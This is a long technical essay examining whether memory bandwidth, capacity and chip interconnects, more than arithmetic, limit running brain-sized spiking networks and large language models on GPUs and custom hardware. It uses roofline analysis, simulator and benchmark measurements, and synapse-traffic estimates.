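# Memory bandwidth and connectivity as limits on running brain-like networks on custom and general-purpose hardware

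## Brain-like networks, processors and memory

A brain is a network of cells that send one another brief electrical signals. Researchers have simulated such networks on computers for decades. Each connection between two cells has its own strength, which the computer stores as a number and must fetch from memory whenever a signal crosses the connection. The human brain has about a thousand times more connections than cells, so a machine running a network wired like a brain may spend most of its time moving numbers and very little doing arithmetic. Whether this happens depends on the network, the chip and how far the signals have to travel. The answer matters for forecasts of AI as well as for neuroscience, because well-known estimates of the hardware needed for human-level AI are based almost entirely on counts of arithmetic operations.

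### Neurons, synapses and weights

In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2020) divides a typical neuron, or nerve cell, into a cell body, branching dendrites that receive signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. The axon splits into many branches, each ending at a synapse, the point of contact with another neuron. When the voltage across a neuron's membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a short pulse of voltage called a spike down the axon to the synapses. The spike can trigger the release of chemicals there that raise or lower the receiving neuron's voltage. A synapse's weight is the expected change in that voltage, positive if it brings the receiving neuron closer to firing and negative if it holds it back. Weights change with the activity of the neurons on either side,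 and neuroscientists regard this as a main mechanism of learning.

A neuron's fan-out is the number of connections that leave it. Mammalian neurons typically have several thousand synapses each and can have more than ten thousand, but each neuron emits only one or a few spikes per second (Pronold, Jordan and colleagues, 2021, *Routing brain traffic through the von Neumann bottleneck*). Most of the network is therefore silent at any moment, but each spike has thousands of destinations.

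Artificial neural networks, including the language models behind chatbots, keep the connection weights but leave out most of the biological detail. Their units pass on ordinary numbers instead of spikes, and the computer multiplies each number by the connection's weight before adding it to the receiving unit's total.

### What a computer does when a neuron fires

NEST, a widely used open-source simulator of spiking networks, shows the procedure clearly. As Pronold and colleagues describe it, the program repeats a cycle of three phases. It updates every neuron, typically in steps of 0.1 milliseconds, and notes which ones fired. It sends the news of those spikes to the processors that hold the target neurons. Then it delivers the spikes, and this is the phase in which the weights come in:

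1. The program finds the place in memory where the firing neuron's list of synapses begins.
2. It reads one synapse from the list. The entry contains the weight, a delay (biological spikes take anything from under 0.1 to over 10 milliseconds to arrive) and the memory address of the target neuron's input buffer.
3. It goes to that buffer and adds the weight to the slot for the right moment.
4. It moves on to the next synapse, until the list ends.

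A synaptic event is one spike crossing one synapse. It requires a single addition, and the rest of the work is finding, reading and writing data. The entries in a list of synapses sit side by side in memory, but their target neurons do not, so the program jumps between distant addresses in what Pronold and colleagues call a practically random pattern. Each synapse in NEST takes up a few tens of bytes.

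*NeuroRing* (Al Hafiz and Podobas, 2026) describes a hardware spiking-network machine that stores each synapse in 64 bits: 32 for the weight, 22 for the destination, 8 for the delay and 2 for synchronisation. The machine ran the cortical microcircuit, a standard test model of the tissue under one square millimetre of sensory cortex, with 77,169 neurons and about 0.3 billion synapses. The model's average fan-out is 3,873, so the machine fetches an average of about 31,000 bytes per spike. The neurons' voltages and currents fit on the chip, but the synapse lists total about 2.4 gigabytes and have to be stored in separate memory.

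### Three meanings of "brain-like"

People use "brain-like" for things that have little in common apart from their many connections, and evidence about one does not always apply to the others.

An emulation copies a particular brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reserves the word for a model that matches a brain's outputs by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biological detail. A simulation, by contrast, matches the outputs by any means. The report's example is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can imitate the writer's style and opinions but will probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions. An emulation would find the memory or report that there was none. Neuroscientists also use "simulation" more loosely, for any program that steps a network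 of model neurons through time. To build an emulation, researchers would need the wiring of the individual brain and a good deal of information about how its cells behave.

A generic spiking network has spiking neurons and realistic fan-out, but its wiring is generated from statistics rather than copied from an individual's brain. In the cortical microcircuit, the probability that two neurons connect depends on the populations they belong to. The test network of Pronold and colleagues is simpler, because any neuron may connect to any other with equal probability. They chose it partly as a worst case, since it has no clusters of neighbours for a computer to exploit. For questions about hardware, a generic network is a fair stand-in for an emulation as long as its fan-out, spike rate and pattern of wiring are realistic, even if it does nothing intelligent.

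A large artificial network may resemble the brain only in what it can do, or in its number of weights. Carlsmith asks about computers that would perform the brain's tasks, and notes that the most efficient way to perform them need not resemble the brain's. Such a network loads memory differently from a spiking network, because it reads its weights layer by layer in an order the programmer knows beforehand, whereas a spiking network reads the connection lists of whichever neurons fired.

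The term "brain-like network" covers all three. Each has very many connections per neuron, and the machine must store a weight for every connection.

### Processors and memory

A conventional computer does arithmetic in a processor and stores numbers in a separate memory, an arrangement called the von Neumann architecture after the mathematician John von Neumann. For each step of a calculation, numbers travel over wires from the memory to the processor, and the result travels back. The brain has no such division, since a synapse both stores its weight and applies it.

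Four quantities describe how well memory supplies the processor with data. Memory capacity is the number of bytes the memory can hold. Memory bandwidth is the number of bytes per second it can deliver to the processor. Latency is the time between requesting data and receiving it. Interconnect bandwidth is the number of bytes per second that can move between one chip or machine and others.

Improving memory capacity, bandwidth or latency does not necessarily improve the other two. Adding capacity does not speed up transfers, and memory with high bandwidth can still be slow to respond to a request. A program that issues many requests together waits for that response about once, but a program that must read each item to find the address of the next waits every time. Spike delivery partly has this problem, because the program learns a target's address only by reading the synapse. Pronold and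 colleagues reordered the work so that NEST could request many targets at once, which, along with other changes, cut simulation time by up to half.

The fast kinds of memory are small. SRAM sits on the processor chip, but it needs several transistors per bit and so takes up a lot of expensive silicon. DRAM needs only one transistor and a capacitor per bit, which makes it much denser and cheaper, but it normally sits on separate chips. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked DRAM mounted beside the processor and connected to it by many short wires. These wires let more data move at once, but the data doesn't start arriving any sooner.

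*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the bandwidth of on-chip SRAM at tens of terabytes per second, HBM3e stacked memory at five to eight, ordinary graphics-card DRAM at about one, and phone DRAM at less than 0.1. The slower memories also use more energy per byte. Fetching a byte from DRAM takes roughly a hundred times as much energy as fetching it from on-chip SRAM. *The Computer Architecture of AI (in 2024)* (2024), an engineer's guide, correctly classifies HBM as off-chip memory, even though it shares a package with the processor. Cerebras and Groq tried to avoid off-chip memory by building chips with only SRAM, but both later had to add external DRAM, according to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026).

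A CPU has a modest number of versatile cores and is good at running programs that branch and jump. A GPU has thousands of simpler arithmetic units that apply the same operation to many numbers together, and the GPUs in AI data centres come with HBM. CPUs, GPUs and clusters of them are general-purpose hardware. Custom hardware has circuits designed for one class of computation, here neural networks. It includes accelerators for artificial networks and also neuromorphic chips, which store connections beside many small neuron processors and usually communicate by spikes. An FPGA falls between general-purpose and custom hardware. Users can rearrange its circuits after manufacture, so designers can try out a custom machine without paying for a new chip. Al Hafiz and Podobas built their custom machine on two FPGAs.

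### A reference network and a reference chip

The calculations in this section use a reference network of 8.6×10¹⁰ neurons and 10¹⁴ synapses, in which each neuron fires once per second and each weight takes one byte. The average fan-out is about 1,160 synapses per neuron, and the weights take up 100 terabytes.

These figures are all uncertain. The neuron count comes from a 2009 study of four male brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates that four brains can place the average only between 73 and 99 billion. A second laboratory used the same method on five female brains and found 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has explained the gap. The number of synapses matters more for memory and is less certain. If synapses outnumber neurons by three to four orders of magnitude, as Pronold and colleagues state, a human brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ of them, which puts the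 reference network near the bottom of the range. One byte per weight is also low, because it leaves out the destination and the delay. The FPGA machine uses eight bytes per synapse and NEST uses a few tens. For both reasons, a realistic spiking model would need more memory than the reference network.

The reference chip is a GPU with 200 gigabytes of memory and a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8×10¹² bytes) per second, and it performs 4×10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. It closely resembles the Blackwell GPU in NVIDIA's eight-GPU DGX B200 server. NVIDIA's newest shipping GPU is Rubin. The first rack-sized Rubin system, the Vera Rubin NVL72, had shipped by the time NVIDIA reported its results on 17 November 2026.

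| | Reference chip | Blackwell GPU (DGX B200) | Rubin GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory capacity | 200 GB | 180 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s | 19.2 TB/s |
| 8-bit operations per second | 4×10¹⁵ | 4.5×10¹⁵ | 17.5×10¹⁵ |

The Blackwell column shows the server's totals divided by eight. Its last entry uses the lower of the two speeds on NVIDIA's datasheet (2026). The other is twice as high but applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications because the weights are zero. The Rubin column comes from NVIDIA's published rack specifications. Links between GPUs are slower than the memory, at 1.8 terabytes per second for each Blackwell GPU and 3 for each Rubin GPU. AMD's competing chip, the Instinct MI455X, came out in July 2026 with 432 gigabytes of memory and a peak memory bandwidth of 23.3 terabytes per second, according to ServerNews' *AMD представила Instinct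 MI455X* (2026).

### The argument from memory

With these pieces in place, the case that memory will hold back brain-like AI rests on four premises:

1. Each synaptic event costs a memory read.
2. General-purpose chips supply far fewer bytes per second than operations per second.
3. Custom chips escape the problem only if the traffic is local, meaning that connected neurons mostly lie on the same chip.
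4. Human-level AI needs a network of this kind and size.

If all four hold, estimates in operations per second understate the hardware that human-level AI requires.

Carlsmith's estimate, the best known of that sort, is compatible with the conclusion. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ operations per second are enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. But he assumes that memory and communication are adequate, and he warns that the figure doesn't show which actual computers would suffice. This assumption matters for the reference chip, which performs four times as many operations per second as Carlsmith's figure but can hold only one five-hundredth of the reference network's weights.

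Some of the premises are less secure than others. Each synaptic event requires a memory read in NEST and the FPGA machine, but not in every system. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights. His program instead recomputed the connections at every time step, which used less memory but required more arithmetic. This works when a formula generates the connections, but it would not work for learned weights unless they could be compressed into a formula. A machine that processes several inputs together can also fetch a weight once and use it several times.

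According to their specifications, the reference chip can perform 500 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, and Rubin can perform about 900. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* confirms that memory bandwidth has improved more slowly than arithmetic. How much this limits a program depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs per byte fetched, which is very low for spike delivery.

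Locality depends partly on how far axons reach, which chip designers do not control. The premise about human-level AI is the most speculative of the four, and researchers disagree about how much of the brain a machine would have to match.

Memory bandwidth may not be the first limit a builder would meet. Zanichelli and colleagues agree that raw processing power is no longer the main hardware bottleneck for simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain. But in their summary they name memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth as the bottlenecks, while the argument's first two premises are about memory bandwidth. The argument's conclusion could therefore be true even if the reason it gives is wrong.

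## Why a neural network can wait on memory rather than arithmetic

To run a neural network, a chip has to fetch the weights from memory and do arithmetic with them. It can fetch one layer's weights while it computes the previous layer, so the slower of the two jobs determines how fast the network runs. Which job is slower depends on the program's arithmetic intensity.

### The roofline rule

Suppose a program performs N operations on D bytes of data, and the chip can perform P operations and fetch B bytes per second. The arithmetic takes N/P seconds and the fetching takes D/B. If the two overlap completely, the program finishes in whichever time is longer. Dividing N by that time gives the program's speed. Since N/D is the arithmetic intensity, I, the result is:

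attainable speed = the lesser of P and B × I

Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published this rule in 2009 as the roofline model, named for the shape of its graph. As intensity rises, attainable speed climbs along a slope set by the bandwidth until it reaches the chip's peak, then stays flat. The slope ends at an intensity of P/B, called the ridge point. A program is memory-bound below the ridge point, where faster arithmetic would not speed it up, and compute-bound above it. The reference chip's ridge point is 500 operations per byte.

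The rule gives an upper limit on speed, because it assumes that data arrive at full bandwidth and that nothing else takes time. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how much text the world's AI chips could generate and starts from the same simplification. It argues that either arithmetic or data transfer often takes so much longer that the other hardly matters, and that chips can overlap the two when their times are close.

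### How arithmetic outgrew bandwidth

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee gave the growing gap between processor and memory speeds its usual name, the memory wall. They were mainly worried about latency. *AI and Memory Wall* (2024) gives a simple version of the argument. Suppose four out of every five numbers are in the cache, a small fast memory on the processor chip, and the fifth must come from DRAM. If that fetch takes more than five clock cycles, DRAM determines how long the program takes, however fast the arithmetic is. Caches postponed the problem for ordinary programs, which tend to use the same data repeatedly. They help much less when a network's weights take up far more space than the cache has, because the chip has usually overwritten each weight before needing it again.

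Over 20 years, according to the same paper, peak arithmetic speed rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold and interconnect bandwidth 30-fold. The ratio of arithmetic speed to DRAM bandwidth therefore grew by about 38% a year. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* reports a smaller gap. From 2012 to 2022, the 64-bit arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold and their bandwidth 17-fold, so the ratio grew by about 17% a year. The price per unit of HBM bandwidth also rose by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while the equivalent price for ordinary DRAM fell by more than half.

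The recent trend in the gap between arithmetic and memory bandwidth is less clear. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) calculates ridge points for 8-bit arithmetic from manufacturers' specifications. They show no steady rise, at 591 for NVIDIA's H100, 412 for the H200, 584 for the B200 and 626 for Google's TPU v7. NVIDIA's newer Rubin has a higher ridge point than any of these. However, Epoch AI finds that the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips is growing 4.1 times a year, faster than their total arithmetic capacity, which is growing 3.4 times. The forecast in *Challenges and Research Directions* that the gap will keep widening may therefore be wrong for the installed stock of chips, at least for now. Even so, a ridge point of several hundred is already high enough that memory bandwidth can limit a neural network's speed.

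Steven Byrnes's *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) quotes an estimate by the AI writer Jacob Cannell, often used in discussions of brain-like AI, that GPUs of about 2022 could perform 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second but fetch only about 10¹² bytes per second from memory, a ratio of 1000:1. Cannell says the ratio was near 1:1 for much of the earlier CPU era. The 1000:1 estimate is right to within a factor of about two for data-centre GPUs, but it depends on the number format. Byrnes lists a gaming card, the RTX 4090, with 8.3×10¹³ operations per second at ordinary precision and the same 10¹² bytes per second, a ratio of 83:1. Both ratios are far higher than a single pass through a network needs.

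### One input, then many

In a dense layer of an artificial network, every input connects to every output. The computer multiplies a matrix of weights by a vector of inputs, using each weight in one multiplication and one addition. With one-byte weights, the arithmetic intensity is 2 operations per byte. The roofline rule caps the reference chip at 2 × 8×10¹² = 1.6×10¹³ operations per second, or 0.4% of its peak.

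A layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs has 100 million weights. Loading them from memory takes 12.5 microseconds, while the arithmetic takes 0.05 microseconds, so the chip's arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the time.

Batching removes most of this waste. If 250 inputs go through the layer together, the chip fetches each weight once and uses it 250 times, and the arithmetic also takes 12.5 microseconds. The other 249 inputs are almost free. (They do add some traffic, because the chip must also read the inputs and write the outputs. At one byte each these come to 5 megabytes, against 100 megabytes of weights, so the true break-even point is slightly above 250.)

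A convolutional network, the classic design for recognising images, gets a similar benefit from a single input. Each of its filters is a small set of weights that the computer applies at every position in the image. A layer of 3×3 filters with 64 input channels and 64 output channels has only 36,864 weights, but on an image of 224 by 224 pixels it uses each of them about 50,000 times. Most of the memory traffic is then image data. Counting both weights and image data at one byte per value, the layer performs about 570 operations per byte, enough to keep the reference chip fully busy with one image.

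A brain receives one stream of experience, so it has no other inputs that could share a fetched weight, and its synapses don't share weights either. Byrnes describes the primary visual cortex as hundreds of thousands of small patches, each handling a tiny part of the visual field, and thinks each probably has to learn edge detection for itself. A faithful emulation would have to store and fetch all of those separate weights. An artificial network that only needed to do the visual cortex's job could share weights across patches, so this part of the problem applies to copies of brains more than to AI in general.

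### What sparse connections change

Each neuron in a brain connects to only a tiny fraction of the others, which lowers the arithmetic intensity further. A synaptic event takes one addition, whereas a weight in a dense layer takes a multiplication and an addition. At one byte per synapse, spike delivery therefore has an arithmetic intensity of one operation per byte.

Arithmetic intensity is lower on a real machine running a sparse network, because the machine must fetch each target's address along with the weight. In a dense matrix, the computer can infer which input and output a weight joins from its position. The FPGA machine uses eight bytes per synapse, which reduces the intensity to one-eighth.

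| Work on the reference chip | Operations per byte | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 convolution, one image | about 570 | 100% |
| Dense layer, 250 inputs | about 480 | 95% |
| Dense layer, one input | 2 | 0.4% |
| Spike delivery, one byte per synapse | 1 | 0.2% |
| Spike delivery, eight bytes per synapse | 0.125 | 0.025% |

The peak in the table overstates the arithmetic speed available for spike delivery. A GPU reaches that peak only when multiplying dense matrices, and scattered additions have to run on its slower general-purpose units. But at ordinary precision, Byrnes's gaming card can still do 83 operations per byte, which is far more than spike delivery can use.

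Scattered reads also waste bandwidth. Memory delivers data in bursts of a fixed size, and *Challenges and Research Directions* puts the minimum at 32 bytes for HBM and 64 for ordinary DRAM. Reading a neuron's own list of synapses wastes little bandwidth because the entries sit side by side. The reference network's average list of 1,160 bytes almost fills 37 bursts of 32 bytes. Updating the target neurons wastes more, because the chip has to fetch 32 bytes to add a weight to a four-byte slot in a distant neuron's input buffer. If every read were like this, the reference chip's 8 terabytes per second would deliver only 1 terabyte per second of useful data. A small model avoids the problem by keeping the input buffers on the chip.

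Splitting the network between chips can also make reading the synapse lists inefficient. If the reference network were wired at random and spread over the 500 reference chips needed to hold it, each chip would hold only two or three of any neuron's synapses, so a spike would make the chip fetch 32 bytes and use only two or three of them.

The alternative is to treat the network as dense and store a zero wherever a connection is missing. The GPU can then use its fast matrix units, but most of the multiplications are by zero. This is impractical for the whole reference network, because a matrix joining every neuron to every other would have about 74 million entries for each real synapse. It is more plausible for small regions, where neighbouring neurons connect more often. A reply to Byrnes's post, apparently by Cannell, estimates that cortical wiring is at least ten times sparser than a dense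 matrix even locally. A dense version would then need 10¹⁵ weights, mostly zeros. At the reply's assumed rate of 100 updates per second, that means 10¹⁷ operations per second in place of about 10¹⁴ synaptic events. Missing connections account for a factor of ten of this difference, and updating neurons that are silent most of the time accounts for a factor of 100. With one copy of the network and no batching, the zeros must also be read from memory, so the dense version wastes bandwidth as well as arithmetic.

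### Text generation as a measured case

Good statistics come from language models, because companies run them constantly and they generate text mostly by multiplying large matrices by single vectors. Nobody has run a human-sized spiking network with realistic wiring on AI accelerators often enough to provide such statistics.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the user's prompt, a phase called prefill. All the prompt's tokens are available from the start, so the chip can process them together and apply each weight it reads to many tokens. The model then generates its answer one token at a time, a phase called decoding. Each new token depends on the previous one, so for a single user the chip has to read the weights again at every step.

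Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, measured how fast four NVIDIA GPUs generated tokens for one user at a time, using three models with seven to eight billion weights. If bandwidth were the only limit, the time per token would equal the bytes read divided by the chip's bandwidth. The slowest GPU, the L4, reached 81% of its peak bandwidth on one model with a short context. The H100 has eleven times the L4's bandwidth but generated tokens only about four times as fast, using 27% of its peak bandwidth.

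Part of the H100's loss comes from launch overhead, the time the CPU takes to start each of the many small operations in a step. When Chen had the GPU replay a recorded sequence of operations, the H100 ran 26% faster and the L4 only 3% faster. Chen attributes the gap to launch overhead, but even with a 26% gain the H100 stays well below half of its peak bandwidth. Launch overhead also doesn't explain why the L4 did worse with long contexts, falling to 35% on one of the models. So single-user decoding uses very little of a GPU's arithmetic, but on a fast GPU more bandwidth would speed up decoding less than proportionally.

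Chen also tested shrinking the weights from 16 bits to 4, which should cut the traffic for weights to a quarter. On the L4, one software package reduced the time per token from 62 milliseconds to 17, close to the full saving. Two others reduced it to only 45 and 59 milliseconds. The first result is strong evidence that bandwidth was the limit on that chip. The other two show that shrinking the weights doesn't always save much time.

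#### Larger batches and the attention cache

A provider with many users can decode for all of them together. In *Mind the Memory Gap*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2025) tested this on an H100 with four fairly small models. For OPT-2.7B, which has 2.7 billion weights, the total running time barely changed until the batch exceeded 32 requests, as the roofline rule predicts when the extra arithmetic fits into time the chip would otherwise spend waiting. Increasing the batch from 1 request to 256 raised output 34-fold, from 225 tokens per second to 7,607.

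Recasens and colleagues found that the gains from batching level off because attention leaves the chip short of memory bandwidth, not because the chip runs out of arithmetic capacity, as earlier researchers had assumed. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each new token to the earlier ones. The model stores its attention results for the earlier tokens in memory, usually called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them, and the chip must read this cache for every new token. Each conversation has its own cache, so batching lets users share the weights but not the caches. As the batch grew, the arithmetic intensity of the matrix multiplications rose while that of attention stayed nearly constant. During attention, the chip spent over half of its cycles waiting for data.

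*SLIM* (2026) reports the same pattern for Mistral-7B. At a batch size of 256, the GPU's memory bandwidth was nearly saturated while its matrix units were still well below their peak.

Larger models can get past the ridge point in their dense layers. *PAPI* (2025) analysed OPT-30B on an A100, whose specifications put its ridge point at about 160 operations per byte. The analysis included speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks all the guesses in one pass. With eight guesses per pass, the dense layers were memory-bound at batches of 4, 8 and 16 and compute-bound above about 32, while attention stayed memory-bound throughout. The dense-layer result roughly matches the roofline rule. A 16-bit weight takes two bytes and needs two operations per token, so the intensity equals the number of tokens in the pass. That gives 128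 operations per byte for a batch of 16, which is below the ridge point, and 256 for a batch of 32, which is above it.

Speculative decoding lets several of a single user's tokens share each weight fetched from memory, because a language model can process a run of tokens together even if they are only guesses. A brain-like recurrent network, in which each neuron's next state depends on the last state of its neighbours, can't do this. Even if it had its future inputs, it would still need the state of every neuron at each step in between.

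Epoch AI combined these effects in a calculation for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs. At four bits each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes, which the rack can read in 0.87 milliseconds. Each user's attention cache, at a typical length of about 8,500 tokens, adds roughly 0.28 gigabytes to the data read at every step. Generating 1,000 tokens for each of B users therefore requires about 868 + 0.5B milliseconds of memory traffic. The arithmetic, including prefill for the next group of prompts, takes about 1.5B milliseconds. The two times are equal at about 870 users, and a larger batch does not increase total output. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, they are equal at 130 users, because the arithmetic for attention grows faster than the memory traffic as the text gets longer.

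Epoch AI then compared the calculation with 111 real runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5. The calculation best matched the runs with the chips at 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak bandwidth, plus a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per token. The bandwidth figure is close to Chen's result for the H100, although here it also reflects the time spent moving data between GPUs.

#### Mixture-of-experts models

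Many of the largest models, including DeepSeek-R1, divide some of their layers into blocks of weights called experts and use only a few experts for each token. R1 has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion per token. For a single user, this cuts memory traffic by a factor of 18, although the machine still needs enough memory to hold all the experts.

With many users, though, a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design makes batching less effective. R1 sends each token to 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, so each expert receives on average 1/32 of the batch. Yuan and Long call this the "MoE tax". They calculate that an H100 needs about 148 simultaneous users to keep its arithmetic units busy with a dense model at four bits per weight, and about 4,700 with R1. A server with eight H100s can hold the attention caches of only about 2,200 long conversations, too few to keep those units busy. In the measurements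 they cite, such a server used about 0.6% of its arithmetic capacity. DeepSeek's own system spread the experts over 144 GPUs, so that each chip held only a few experts and served a much larger pool of users, and it used 20 to 25% of its capacity.

Sharing fetched weights helps least when there are few users. If experts were assigned to tokens at random, 16 users would together use about 40% of the experts in a layer, and each expert fetched would serve only 1.25 tokens on average. With 100 users, nearly every expert would already be in use, so further users would add little weight traffic.

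Memory bandwidth limits a spiking network far more severely. Suppose an operator runs many identical copies of the reference network, each with different inputs, in steps of one millisecond. A given neuron fires in only about one copy in a thousand at each step, so only those copies use its synapse list. To use each one-byte weight 500 times per fetch, as the reference chip requires, the operator would need about 500,000 copies. Batching works well for dense networks because every input uses every weight, whereas spiking networks save energy by using only the weights of neurons that fire.

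### Whether batching favours large operators

If one fetch can serve hundreds of users, a company with many customers can generate each token much more cheaply than someone running the same model alone. The reference chip needs about 250 simultaneous users for a dense model. If each customer generates text for ten minutes a day, spread evenly around the clock, the company needs 36,000 customers, or over a million for a mixture-of-experts model like R1. On this view, running AI models has economies of scale much as training them does, and a few large providers will tend to dominate.

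Yuan and Long estimate that a $350,000 eight-GPU server running R1 for 16 people at a comfortable speed costs about $21 per million tokens. A 96-GPU cluster with thousands of users costs $0.26 per million, about 80 times less. They are arguing for a rival product, a cheap accelerator for small operators, so they have a reason to make GPUs look bad at small scale. They attribute the gap almost entirely to better use of the GPUs' arithmetic capacity, which seems too strong. At four bits per weight, R1 takes up about 400 gigabytes, which eight H100s can read 67 times a second. The server managed only 17 tokens per second for each user, so it would have used only a quarter of its bandwidth even if it had read every expert at every step. Some of the gap must therefore come from software and other overheads that a small operator could reduce.

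In Epoch AI's calculation, the advantage of batching stops growing at about 870 users per rack, or 130 with longer prompts, so a company with ten full racks gains no more from batching than a company with one. Larger batches also slow the output each user receives. Yuan and Long's small server could bring its cost down to $9.41 by serving 100 people, but each would get only six tokens per second, which is slower than most people read.

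A single customer can also fill a batch, for example a company whose staff run many AI agents. Epoch AI cites a report that Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in a month, or about 23 million per second. Work that can wait, such as processing a large archive overnight, is also easy to batch. For someone who needs only a small model, poor use of the chip may not matter much. Chen's L4 generated nearly 60 tokens per second for one user with 4-bit weights, even though most of its arithmetic units were idle. Chips with less arithmetic capacity for each byte of bandwidth would leave fewer units idle.

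The economies of scale in serving today's language models depend on many users sharing one set of weights. A brain changes its synapses as it learns. If a provider gave each customer a copy of a brain-like network that did the same, the copies would gradually diverge, and the provider would have to store and fetch a separate set of weights for each one. Batching could still help with any parts that stayed the same, but fetching the rest would take as much bandwidth for each additional customer as for the first.

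## How much memory traffic a brain-sized network creates

Caches and batching do little for a single copy of the reference network, so a machine has to fetch a weight from memory for almost every synaptic event. Three factors determine how many bytes per second this takes:

traffic = synapses × events per synapse per second × bytes per event

For the reference network, the product is 10¹⁴ × 1 × 1 = 10¹⁴ bytes per second. Thirteen reference chips together have that much bandwidth but could hold less than 3% of the weights.

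### How uncertain the three factors are

Researchers estimate the number of synapses by counting them in small tissue samples and scaling up, which leaves the total uncertain by about a factor of ten. *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015), by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, uses 1.8 to 3.2×10¹⁴ synapses, about two to three times the reference figure.

The firing rate is less certain still. *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* (Grace, 2015) estimates that the average neuron fires 0.1 to 2 times per second. Electrode recordings often give higher rates, partly because experimenters find active neurons more easily than silent ones. The formula should use the average rate at which synapses carry spikes, but Grace says this has been too hard to discover, so it uses the neurons' average firing rate instead. The two rates could differ noticeably, because an average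 over neurons mainly describes cells with a minority of the synapses. About four-fifths of human neurons are in the cerebellum, and most of those are tiny granule cells, whereas most synapses are in the cortex.

One byte is probably enough for the weight. Thomas Bartol and colleagues estimated in 2015, from the sizes of synapses in a rat's hippocampus, that a synapse can have about 26 distinguishable strengths, which a computer can record in five bits. The target's address needs more space. If 500 chips share the reference network, each holds 172 million neurons, so an address takes 28 bits. With a few bits for the delay, a compact entry takes about five bytes. The FPGA machine's eight bytes are therefore not far from the minimum for arbitrary wiring, while NEST's few tens of bytes could be reduced.

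Learning adds traffic because the machine must write each changed weight back to memory. If every event changes a weight, traffic doubles. Many learning rules also depend on when the receiving neuron fires, so a spike can change the weights of a neuron's incoming synapses as well as its outgoing ones. The incoming weights are stored in the lists of a thousand or so other neurons, and updating them immediately would take about a thousand scattered reads and writes. A simulator can avoid this by keeping a short record of each neuron's recent spikes and applying the changes when it next reads each synapse. Learning may also require more memory per weight, since a one-byte number cannot record a change smaller than its last digit unless the program rounds up or down at random.

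| | Low | Reference network | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Events per synapse per second | 0.1 | 1 | 2 |
| Bytes per event | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Traffic without learning, bytes/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁴ | 6×10¹⁶ |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 6,000. The true figure is unlikely to be near either, because all three factors would have to be wrong in the same direction, but it is probably above the reference value. With 2×10¹⁴ synapses, eight bytes per synapse and one spike per neuron per second, the traffic is 1.6×10¹⁵ bytes per second.

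### Reading on each spike or at fixed intervals

The formula so far assumes event-driven reading, in which the program reads a synapse only when a spike reaches it. In clock-driven reading, the program instead reads every weight at fixed intervals, whether or not a spike has arrived. NEST updates neurons at fixed intervals but reads synapses only when spikes arrive.

A clock-driven machine that reads all of the reference network's weights 100 times a second creates 10¹⁴ × 100 × 1 = 10¹⁶ bytes per second of traffic, a hundred times the event-driven figure. It would fetch a thousand times as much data as necessary at the lowest plausible firing rate, 0.1 spikes per second, and fifty times as much as necessary at two spikes per second.

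Most artificial networks read every weight at every step because their units have something to send each time. A dense language model that generates 100 tokens per second for one user therefore reads its weights 100 times a second. The same rate is reasonable for a brain-like network without spikes, because it updates each unit every 10 milliseconds, roughly the time over which a real neuron adds up its inputs. Reading every weight also keeps the order of reading fixed, so the program can store the weights in that order and use every byte of each burst that the memory delivers.

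With random wiring, event-driven reading wastes most of each 32-byte burst. Counting whole bursts raises the reference network's weight traffic from 10¹⁴ to about 1.2×10¹⁵ bytes per second, still only an eighth of the clock-driven version's traffic.

### Whether the memory fills up before the bandwidth runs out

A chip's bandwidth-to-capacity ratio is the number of times per second it can read its entire memory. For the reference chip, the ratio is 8×10¹² ÷ 2×10¹¹ = 40 per second. Based on the manufacturers' specifications, it is about 44 for NVIDIA's Blackwell, 54 for AMD's MI455X and 67 for Rubin.

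The reference network's 100 terabytes of weights fill 500 reference chips, which together can move 4×10¹⁵ bytes per second. Event-driven reading uses only 2.5% of that bandwidth, so memory capacity is the tighter limit. Clock-driven reading needs 10¹⁶ bytes per second, so bandwidth is the tighter limit. Supplying it takes 1,250 chips, and the weights would fill only 40% of their memory.

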